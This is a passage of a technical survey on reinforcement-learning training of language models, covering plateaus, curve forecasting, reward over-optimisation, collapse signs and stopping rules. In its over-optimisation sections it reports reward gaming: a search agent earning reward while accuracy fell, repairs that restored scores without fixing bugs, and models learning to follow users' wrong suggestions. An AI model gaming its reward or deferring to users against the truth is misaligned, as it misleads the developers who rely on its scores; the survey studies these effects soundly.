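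*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves results about how long plateaus last in an idealised setting. The model must apply $L$ operations to a starting state in the right order, and it earns a reward only if the final state is right. It is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly. Training changes only its attention, which picks the next operation. The proofs also assume that the number of possible states, $d$, is very large, and that lucky shortcuts to the right final state are very rare.

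Under these assumptions the average reward on problems of length $L$ is roughly

$$\frac1d+\left(1-\frac1d\right)\Delta^L,$$

where $\Delta$ is the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. It is close to the accuracy of a single step. The training signal is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$, so it is tiny for long problems until single steps become reliable.

If $\Delta$ were the same at every length, raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 would lift the reward on 5-step problems from 59% to 95%, and on 45-step problems from under 1% to 64%. Most of the improvement in $\Delta$ happens while the reward on long problems is still low. Huang and colleagues find that training on short problems keeps strengthening the skill that long ones need, even after the reward on the short ones has almost stopped rising.

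When training mixes problems of different lengths, the duration of the plateau therefore depends on the gaps between those lengths. If each length is a modest multiple of the one before, the longer problems start to improve while the shorter ones still supply a useful signal. If the gaps are very wide, the model has to become almost perfect on one length before it makes visible progress on the next, and the number of steps in the plateau is proportional to $d^{C-1}$, where $C$ is a constant describing the model's existing skill at single operations. With moderate gaps the exponent is much smaller. For $C = 10$ and lengths that double each time, it falls from 9 to at most about 0.7.

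Huang and colleagues also trained real language models to multiply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% accuracy on three-digit or four-digit numbers within 100 steps, but scored zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 steps when it trained on those alone. When the training mix contained every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on the longer problems rose sharply, one length after another. When the mix contained only three, six and nine digits, the model went through a long plateau and never learned the nine-digit problems. A 4-billion-parameter model learned five-digit and even six-digit multiplication without easier problems in the mix.

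These experiments support the idea that intermediate problems can end a plateau. A developer can't use the theory to predict how many more steps a particular run needs, because nobody knows the theory's constants for a real model. The theory also varies only problem length, as Huang and colleagues point out, while real problems can be hard because they require rare knowledge or a search through many options.

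### A plateau with plenty of informative groups

In other runs, the curve stays flat although many groups still contain both right and wrong answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which position a particular Hacker News user would take in a discussion, given that user's earlier comments (*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*). Averaged over three seeds, accuracy on 283 validation questions rose from 21.4% to 25.0% by step 150 and was 25.4% at step 300, a further gain of about one question.

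The share of groups with nonzero advantages was 44.0% in the first 50 steps and 40.3% in the last 50. If the model had a 25% chance of answering each question correctly, about 90% of its groups of eight would have had nonzero advantages. The actual share was less than half of that, so there must have been many questions that the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong.

Two groups in five still supplied a signal, so a lack of signal can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a user's past comments don't contain enough information to predict the next position, in which case more steps wouldn't help. With 300 steps of data, nobody can rule out a later rise, but this plateau differs from the one in the factory puzzles, where almost no answers were right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also used a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Such a penalty can change the weights even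 when every advantage is zero, so a change in the weights doesn't prove that the model is learning from the reward.

### When the measure lags behind the policy

An all-or-nothing score can hide a large relative improvement. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase in correct answers, but it is invisible on an axis from 0 to 100%. A logarithmic axis shows it if the test includes enough attempts. The share of tests passed, which Sun and colleagues used, can also show early progress, but it can mislead too, since it levelled off both in the run that later succeeded and in the one that never did.

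Partial credit can also raise the reward curve without the model solving more tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained to write programs with computer-checked proofs earns some reward for a program that compiles but fails verification. The paper therefore treats its rising curve as progress with the checking software, not as evidence that the model proves more programs correct.

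Changes in the batch can keep the training reward flat while the policy improves. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) trains coding agents with dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose groups are uninformative. The average training reward stayed flat under every method in the paper, while the validation curves tracked learning.

A run can also level off on one held-out test while still improving on another. Khatri and colleagues found that small-batch runs stopped improving early on outside benchmarks, while their scores kept rising on held-out problems from the same collection as the training data. A developer who plotted only one of these results would have misjudged the other.

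### Diagnosing a plateau

Training reward, uninformative groups and held-out score together narrow down the cause of the flat curve. In the table, the held-out score comes from a checker that the developer trusts.

| Training reward | Uninformative groups | Held-out score | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | All, with every answer wrong | Zero | Problems out of reach, or software that misreads the answers | Read some answers, then add partial credit or easier problems |
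| Near zero | Most, but slowly becoming fewer | Near zero | Rare successes becoming more common | Plot on a logarithmic scale and continue |
| Flat at a middling level | Many, some all right and some all wrong | Flat | Too few problems of intermediate difficulty | Add problems between the solved and the unsolved ones |
| Flat at a middling level | Few | Flat | Limit of this recipe, or updates too small or too noisy to help | Change the settings, data or model |
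| Near maximum | Most, with every answer right | Flat and high | Mastered training problems | Stop, or add harder problems |
| Near maximum | Most, with every answer accepted | Flat and low | Faulty checker or reward | Read answers that earned full reward |
| Flat | Discarded and replaced | Rising | Changing mix of problems | Continue and follow the held-out score |

When the reward is zero, Verma suggests first checking the variation within groups, the code that extracts the answer and any reward for correct formatting. If the reward is above zero but the share of solved problems stays flat, the first thing to check is whether the model can reach a solution at all. Sampling 100 or more answers per problem from the current checkpoint helps to show this and takes far less compute than several hundred more updates. If even a few answers are right, training has something to reinforce.

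The table can't show for certain that a run has reached its limit. A run that fits the fourth row might still improve after a change of learning rate, and a run with no successes in 128 attempts per problem might succeed in the next thousand attempts.

### Extrapolating a curve

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict how far a run would rise. They fitted held-out pass rates with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

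$$R_C = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $C$ is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point.
- $R_0$ is the pass rate before training.
- $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- $B$ controls how steep the rise is. A larger $B$ packs more of the gain into the compute around the midpoint.

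For the longest run, the curve fitted to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.70. The run then continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the new points closely followed the predicted curve.

A power law, $A - D/C^B$ with $D$ a constant, did much worse than the sigmoid. Power laws are the usual curves for predicting the results of pretraining (the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text). Fitted to the same results, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem, although the real curve levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid still gave 0.645. The two formulas nearly coincide at high compute, so the difference comes from the early part of the run. A power law can't match a slow start followed by faster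 improvement, so including that part in the fit distorts the estimate of the ceiling.

The successful forecast was easier than it sounds because, by the fitted formula, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. The predicted rise over the second half of the run was therefore at most about 3 points, and assuming no change would have been wrong by no more than that. The other long forecasts also began late. For a larger model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the run up to 45,000, a period in which the fitted curve rises from 90% to 98% of its eventual gain.

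Well before the midpoint, no fit can determine the ceiling. While $C$ is small, the formula reduces to

$$R_C-R_0\approx (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B,$$

so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same early curve. With $B = 1.7$, doubling the eventual gain and moving the midpoint 1.5 times as far out makes almost no difference at first. The curve has to start bending before anyone can say where it will level off.

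The ceiling also varies between runs. Khatri and colleagues trained three runs of ScaleRL, their recommended recipe, and the fitted ceilings differed from the central value by at most 0.015. They took 0.02 as the margin of error for comparing recipes. Three runs are a small basis for that margin, and other recipes may vary more. When they removed the components of ScaleRL one at a time, all the fitted ceilings fell within the margin, so those experiments can show that a component speeds up training but not that it raises the ceiling.

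### Early leaders that finish lower

Extrapolation matters most when a slow recipe has the higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues trained one version with answers of up to about 14,000 tokens and another with answers of up to about 32,000. The short-answer version had a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.610, while the long-answer version had a midpoint of 11,272 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.645. By these fits, after 4,000 GPU-hours the short-answer version had made 70% of its eventual gain and the long-answer version only 12%. A developer who compared them then would have picked the short-answer version, but the long-answer version eventually overtook it.

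Batch size had a similar effect. Larger batches did worse than smaller ones at first but finished higher. A comparison after a fixed small amount of compute therefore favours recipes that learn quickly, regardless of how well they eventually perform. Such a comparison may suit a developer with a small budget, but it is a poor way to choose a recipe for a run 20 times as long.

### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

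A much broader test gave less encouraging results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 682 public training runs, including 150 reinforcement-learning runs from more than 20 repositories. Each forecasting method was used to predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. Language models also received the run's settings, description and code.

The study scores each forecast by how much smaller its typical error is than the error from repeating the last observed value. A score of 0.43 means the error is 43% smaller, and 1 means a perfect forecast. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reinforcement-learning runs, the best language model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method only 0.13. Claude's score dropped to 0.33 without the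 description and code, so part of its advantage came from information that isn't in the curve.

Failures were hard to predict too. Xinran Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Limited to one false alarm per five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of the failures.

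The models' forecasts also didn't help to choose which reinforcement-learning runs in a group to continue after 20% of training. They did no better than keeping the runs that were ahead at that point. The forecasts did save compute on pretraining runs.

These results are compatible with those of Khatri and colleagues because the conditions were very different. Their good forecasts came from recipes that stayed stable, and some of the recipes they compared broke down before reaching a ceiling, a problem the next section covers. The public runs came from many projects, and nobody had selected them for stability.

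Khatri and colleagues' data were also much less noisy than the public logs. Each point averages 16,000 answers to the same held-out problems, so randomness in the answers adds an error of at most 0.4 percentage points. The public logs mostly contain whatever the training software recorded. An average reward over 48 freshly drawn problems can easily be several points off, and that noise can hide a slow trend.

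The forecasts also start from different points in training. Khatri and colleagues discarded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the score rises quickly and irregularly there. They then fitted a curve to the remaining data up to a third or a half of the run. A forecaster who has only the first fifth of a public run may have little data beyond the irregular start.

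Even with clean data, a single sigmoid can rise only once, so one fitted to the first few hundred steps of the factory puzzles could not have predicted the jump. Khatri and colleagues' pass rates average over problems of many difficulties. If those problems become solvable at different times, their jumps blend into a smooth curve. This is probably part of why the overall pass rate was so predictable. But a smooth, flattening average can also hide a group of hard problems that the model is only beginning to learn. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking such problems separately.

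### Choosing which runs to continue

Early screening only has to pick out some runs that will end well, not forecast their final scores. In *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 390 PPO runs, covering three small control tasks, 13 learning rates and ten seeds. After 10% of training, they tried to identify the successful runs, defined as those whose final return was in the top 20% for their task.

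One rule based on early return alone kept 26 runs, of which 11 (42%) were successful. A second rule added a measure of how evenly each neuron in the network splits a fixed set of inputs into those that activate it and those that don't. It kept only 11 runs, of which nine (82%) were successful, and missed 72 other successful runs. The 95% confidence interval for that 82% runs from about 48% to 98%. When the rules were loose enough to keep about 40 runs, adding the neuron measure made almost no difference.

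Missing most of the good runs may not matter to someone who needs a single good policy. Training all 390 runs to the 10% mark and finishing only 26 takes about 16% of the compute of finishing them all, and yields 11 successful policies. Missing good runs matters much more to someone comparing recipes, since the discarded runs may include some that learn slowly but would eventually perform very well. The 13 learning rates covered a thousandfold range, so much of the screening probably consisted of rejecting bad learning rates. It is less clear whether the screening could separate lucky from unlucky runs of one recipe.

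Some projects screen even earlier, when they choose which supervised checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from. Aphale and Liu found that the checkpoint with the best score can be a poor starting point. They trained their 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. More passes raised its first-attempt score, but after reinforcement learning the best share of problems solved within ten attempts fell from 81% to 48%. The longer training had made the model's answers too similar, which left fewer groups with a mix of right and wrong answers.

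Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better guide than the score. Aphale and Liu propose rejecting a checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18, and stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. In their 400-step runs, stopping at step 150 saves 62.5% of the compute.

Both thresholds need testing elsewhere. A second model, with 6.7 billion parameters, kept the same ranking before and after reinforcement learning. Its lowest entropy was 0.185, just above the proposed limit, while the first model's was 0.12. Any limit between those values would have separated the two models equally well. The regular tests during training also used only 40 problems.

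## When further training makes the policy worse

A policy can get worse while its training curve is still rising. Training improves the reward the developer specified, which is often only a proxy for what the developer wants. Over-optimisation begins when true quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Collapse is easier to see, because performance drops sharply and stays down until someone intervenes. Training can also change behaviour that the plotted metrics don't measure.

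### A formula for over-optimisation

Developers train many language models against a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, and training tends to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Measuring how much this hurts quality would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which supplied the "true" preferences. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its comparisons, then trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters to score well with a proxy. Because the fixed model could score any answer, they could track both true and proxy reward throughout training. The true reward rose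 and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

They measured progress by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained policy gives to an answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under the starting policy. If every answer the policy now gives is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

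$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where the starting policy has a reward of zero and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The reward at the peak is $\beta d^*$. The reward falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

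| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 5.02 (peak) |
| 30 | 900 | 4.49 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.11 |
| 54.6 | 2,981 | 0 |

In these experiments the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run's true reward peaked at step 1,000, it would therefore fall back to its starting value by about step 2,700.

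The peak is hard to predict because small changes in $\beta$ move it a long way. Changing $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from $d = 20$ to $d = 55$, and changing it to 0.30 moves the peak to $d = 10$, yet at $d = 5$ the three curves still give similar rewards of 3.0, 3.4 and 2.6. With $\beta = 0.25$, however, the true reward stays within 7% of its maximum from $d = 14$ to $d = 28$, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little.

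Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly means choosing lucky noise, and the share of the proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

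With equal variances, half of the gain is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. The true reward can fall only if the proxy's errors have some other structure, for example if the proxy badly overrates certain unusual answers that training eventually reaches.

Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with larger proxy models and with more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on the peak, which came at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

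The formula can't be right near the start, where it gives an infinitely steep rise. The most convincing forecast was for a different method, best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ for that method from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

### What later work added

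Some newer methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the rise and fall in quality seems more general than the particular formula. Two formulas that agree over the measured range can still place a later peak at different values of $d$.

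Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons. Whatever the method, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

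where $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, the bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, which is $d$. This accounts for the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound, and only more data can.

The gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true preferences. It fitted the best achievable reward well, though $\ln M$ alone fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies. The result supports limiting $K$ according to the amount of data. But because they selected or reweighted answers from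 a fixed model instead of training a policy, it doesn't establish when a reinforcement-learning run will start to decline.

### Rewards that a program computes

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so no reward model is needed. This removes one source of error, because the policy has no learned reward model to exploit. But the program checks only what somebody wrote into it, and that can still be a proxy for the intended goal. So it is only partly true that such checks avoid the over-optimisation risk of learned reward models, a common view stated in *Structure Over Scale* (2026).

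In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) inserted bugs into machine-learning projects and had language models repair them. A natural check is whether the project's performance returns to its original level. With ten injected changes per project, 69% of Claude Opus 5's attempts passed that check, but only 53% also fixed the bugs, according to a reviewer model given a list of the bugs. A reward based on performance alone would have counted the other 16% of attempts as complete successes. The approximate checker described in the previous section had a similar gap, and training widened it until the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer.

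A program also computed the reward for Verma's search agent, whose accuracy fell while its reward stayed near 0.50. The reward summed five parts: the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer (F1), a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. An agent could score well on the last four without answering correctly.

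At step 500 the reward was rising and accuracy was about 26.8%. By step 1,000 accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%, although the agent looked disciplined, with about 88% of its answers grounded in retrieved text and only about one search per question. At step 1,302 its answers ran past the length limit and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the underlying problem.

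This is one run, and the strength of its evidence depends on the test size. Verma used about 36 questions per dataset at some times and 500 at others. On a single 500-question test, a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference. On 36 questions, the same fall would be well within the noise. The later collapse is large enough to detect with a less precise test.

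Verma repaired the reward by making the other four parts count only to the extent that the answer was right:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A,$$

where $A$ is the total of the other parts and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose good search habits are worth $A = 0.4$. Under the plain sum, a completely wrong answer with good habits earns 0.4 and a right one earns 1.4. Under the new formula they earn 0 and about 1.29. In Verma's account, this stopped the agent from gaining reward by getting worse. Dropping the other parts entirely did not work, because a run trained on F1 alone collapsed into needless searching, and Verma ended it at about step 600. The repair also has a precondition. If the agent is almost never right, the formula gives it almost no reward for anything, and it has little to learn from.

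### Held-out scores that peak and decline

Wu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair the projects, under three curricula. One used only easy tasks with 1 to 5 injected changes, another used only hard tasks with 30 to 34, and the third went from easy through medium to hard. Held-out scores eventually declined under all three. They fell during a 50-step extension after step 150 under the easy curriculum, and dropped sharply after step 400 under the hard one. Under the combined curriculum, they rose from 0.44 to 0.63 during the hard stage, then declined after step 72 of that stage. Wu and colleagues call this late-stage overfitting and used the checkpoint with the highest held-out score from each run.

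The held-out tasks were new bugs in projects that the model had already trained on, so unfamiliar projects can't explain the declines. Chance can explain part of them, because each held-out set had only 29 to 32 tasks, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually followed by lower ones even if the policy has stopped changing. A small decline after the best checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that further training did harm. The sharp drop under the hard curriculum is stronger evidence, but there appears to be only one run per curriculum. The experiment shows that extra training can hurt performance on these tasks, but a developer can't use it to predict that another run will start to decline at step 150 or step 400.

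### Collapse and its warning signs

The reward still looks good while over-optimisation makes the policy worse. It does fall when the policy collapses, but by then the developer may have lost days of computing time, so it helps to watch measurements that change earlier.

One of these is answer length. Models that learn to reason often write longer answers as training goes on, and the software cuts off answers at a length limit. A truncated answer usually lacks a final result, so it gets no reward for correctness even if the reasoning was sound. Khatri and colleagues found that with a batch of 768 answers, training typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers were truncated. Performance then fell and did not recover without intervention. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when truncations passed 10%, and a standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about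 6,000. Runs of ScaleRL, their recommended recipe, had far fewer truncations.

| Run | Truncated answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Several recipes, batch of 768 | 10% to 15% | Usually became unstable |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters, batch of 768 | Under 5% for more than 90% of training | Stable |
| ScaleRL, same model, batch of 2,048 | Occasionally about 7% | Stable |
| ScaleRL, same model, longer answers allowed | Brief rise to about 4%, then under 2% | Stable |
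| ScaleRL, larger model | Under 2% | Stable |

Khatri and colleagues suggest that truncation does harm by leaving fewer usable answers in each batch. This probably doesn't fully explain the harm, because losing 15% of 768 answers leaves about 650, and ScaleRL trained predictably with a batch of only 512. Rising truncation may partly be a symptom of answer lengths that are already out of control. Either way, it is a useful warning sign, though the 10% threshold comes from one group's mathematics runs.

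A high truncation rate can also be harmless if the developer caused it. During the hard stage of the combined curriculum, Wu and colleagues cut the turn limit per task from 80 to 60. The share of attempts that hit the limit jumped from 42% to 81%, and the reward dipped. The model then learned to finish sooner, the share fell to 19% by the end of the run, and the reward recovered. Stopping at the dip would have ended the run before it recovered. It's worth checking whether a setting changed at the same step before treating a sudden change as a collapse.

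A second warning sign is disagreement between two pieces of software. For speed, large projects usually generate answers with one program and update the weights with another. Both hold the same model, but they round numbers differently and so give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(\text{token})},$$

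which ought to be 1 when the weights are identical. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training program gives it 0.013. The ratio is 1.3. GRPO commonly stops reinforcing a token once the ratio passes 1.2, on the assumption that the policy has already moved far enough. Here the policy hasn't moved at all, and the algorithm discards a useful signal because of a rounding difference.

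Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by having both programs compute the model's final layer in 32-bit precision. This raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of their recipe. The change made little difference to the finished recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model but helped on a larger one. Some mismatch is unavoidable when the sampling program also runs a few updates behind. A ratio that drifts further from 1 during the run is more worrying than a small constant gap.

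Entropy is the most popular warning sign and the hardest to interpret. When entropy is very low, the policy's answers are nearly identical, so few groups have the mixed rewards it learns from. Verma treats entropy as a signal that moves before the reward does, and also describes the opposite failure, in which entropy explodes. Aphale and Liu's thresholds, described in the previous section, are based on the same idea.

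However, entropy normally falls during training. It fell in every experiment in which Khatri and colleagues tracked it, whatever the batch size, answer length or model size. Two ScaleRL runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch did much better on outside tests throughout, so entropy alone is a poor measure of how good a policy is. A rule as simple as "stop when entropy falls" would have ended both runs, although both were stable. Extreme entropy might still be a sign of imminent collapse, since two stable runs can't rule that out.

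### Traits that nobody plots

Training can change properties of a policy besides its score, such as how readily it agrees with the user, even if they aren't part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

Give each answer a trait score $s$, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one update multiplies the probability of that answer. The average trait then changes by

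$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The second term covers cases in which the same answer gets a different trait score after the update. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. Suppose 20% of answers are flattering, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The share of flattering answers rises to $0.2 \times 1.2 = 24\%$, and the covariance is $0.24 - 0.20 = 0.04$, which accounts for the whole change. The update may have favoured those answers for a reason other than flattery, such as their being correct more often.

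Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, except in a control condition, and the model earned a reward only for the right answer. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Each of the six conditions had three seeds, which made 18 runs of 100 updates each. The researchers then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer.

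When 90% of the suggestions were right, two of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong one. The same happened in two of three runs at 75% and one of three at 50%. In the other conditions the effect was near zero. Runs of the same recipe ended with opposite habits, so an average over the three seeds would describe none of them. It may not be possible to tell from the reward curve which habit a run has learned. At 90%, a model that always follows the suggestion gets 90% of questions right without doing any arithmetic, while the control runs, which did the arithmetic, reached 99%.

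The Price estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over seeds. The equation is true by definition for such a trait, so the close match shows that a few samples from neighbouring checkpoints are enough to estimate the covariance. A further experiment, with three seeds, tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 updates. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, then levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving.

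One objection is that following a suggestion that is usually right is a good way to earn reward, so it is closer to a learned shortcut than to an accidental by-product. A five-seed simulation in the same paper fits the idea of hitchhiking better, because the trait spread even though it had no effect on the reward and was only correlated with answer quality. The equation explains changes between existing checkpoints but doesn't forecast later ones. Developers using it must also decide in advance which traits to measure.

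### Long runs that kept improving

Long training is not bad in itself. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues continued for 7,400 steps without instability, and its held-out score was still rising slowly at the end, as their fitted curve had predicted. ScaleRL has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The run's reward came from checking mathematics answers, and the held-out problems came from the same collection, so the reward and the goal were less likely to diverge than in a run with a reward model. In the factory puzzles of Sun and colleagues, nearly all of the improvement came after about 450 steps with almost no success, so stopping during those steps would have missed it.

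Khatri and colleagues also describe an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. ProRL combined a KL penalty with policy resets and entropy controls, and the model rivaled larger ones on some tests. The project used these measures together, so its success doesn't show which were necessary.

The most common alternative to stopping early is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The policy then moves away only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty brought no measurable improvement over stopping early. It made the true reward level off sooner, but the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings.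 A penalty still limits the damage in a run that nobody is watching closely.

Repairing the reward, as Verma's formula does, can do more because it changes what further training leads to. Wu and colleagues switched to a reward that also counts how many individual bugs the model fixed, because a model could reach maximum performance with bugs still in place. Their held-out scores eventually declined anyway, so a better reward may only postpone the problem. Developers who use a reward model can retrain it on new human comparisons of the current policy's answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Soubki and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait. The penalty would itself be a proxy, and a policy might learn to avoid the measurement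 without losing the trait.

The right response depends on the cause. If the reward is sound and the run collapsed because of truncation or a software mismatch, the developer can fix the problem and resume from a checkpoint saved before it began. If the policy has been exploiting the reward, continuing from the latest checkpoint keeps the behavior it has learned, so the safer choice is usually to repair the reward and restart from a checkpoint that predates the exploitation. Finding that checkpoint requires held-out scores or trait measurements recorded during the run, because the reward curve may have looked fine throughout.

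## Stopping rules and the choice of a checkpoint

Developers need one rule for ending a run and another for choosing which checkpoint to keep. They often use the same held-out score for both, and noise in that score affects the two decisions differently.

### Five common rules

The examples here use a test of 200 questions, drawn anew for each evaluation, and a policy that answers about 60% of the questions correctly. The standard error of one score is then $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points.

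The simplest rule is a fixed budget:

1. Choose the number of training steps in advance.
2. Train for that long and keep the last checkpoint.

This rule uses no test scores, so test noise doesn't affect it. The risk is that the policy needed more steps, or that it had already started to get worse.

A target score ends the run as soon as the policy seems good enough:

1. Choose a target and test the policy at regular intervals.
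2. Stop at the first score that reaches the target, and keep that checkpoint.

Noise makes this rule stop too early. Suppose the target is 65% and the policy stays at 60%. Each test has about an 8% chance of reaching the target by luck, so over 20 tests the rule wrongly stops the run about 80% of the time. If the checkpoint must also pass a second test on new questions, the figure falls to about 13%.

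Patience with a minimum improvement ends a run that has stopped setting records:

1. Choose a patience $P$ and a minimum improvement $\delta$. Record the first score as the best so far.
2. If a later score beats the best by more than $\delta$, record it, save the checkpoint and reset the counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
3. When the counter reaches $P$, stop and keep the saved checkpoint.

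One lucky score can stop a run that is still improving. Suppose the policy gains half a point between tests, and one score comes out 7 points too high. With a patience of five and no minimum improvement, there is a 73% chance that none of the next five scores beats it. On a flat curve, noise can prolong the run, because lucky scores keep setting new bests. The chance that none of the next $P$ scores beats the best of $n$ earlier ones is then $n/(n+P)$. With a patience of five, this chance is 50% after five tests and 80% after 20.

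Requiring a minimum improvement prevents some of these false records, but it can end a slow, steady run. A policy that gains half a point per test needs seven tests to exceed a 3-point minimum, so a patience of five tests ends the run even without noise. The patience must also be longer than any plateau the developer is willing to wait through, such as the 450 nearly flat steps in the factory puzzles.

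Counting consecutive declines is meant to catch runs that are getting worse:

1. Choose a number of declines $k$.
2. After each test, add one to the counter if the score is lower than the previous one. Otherwise, reset it to zero.
3. When the counter reaches $k$, stop and keep the checkpoint with the highest score so far.

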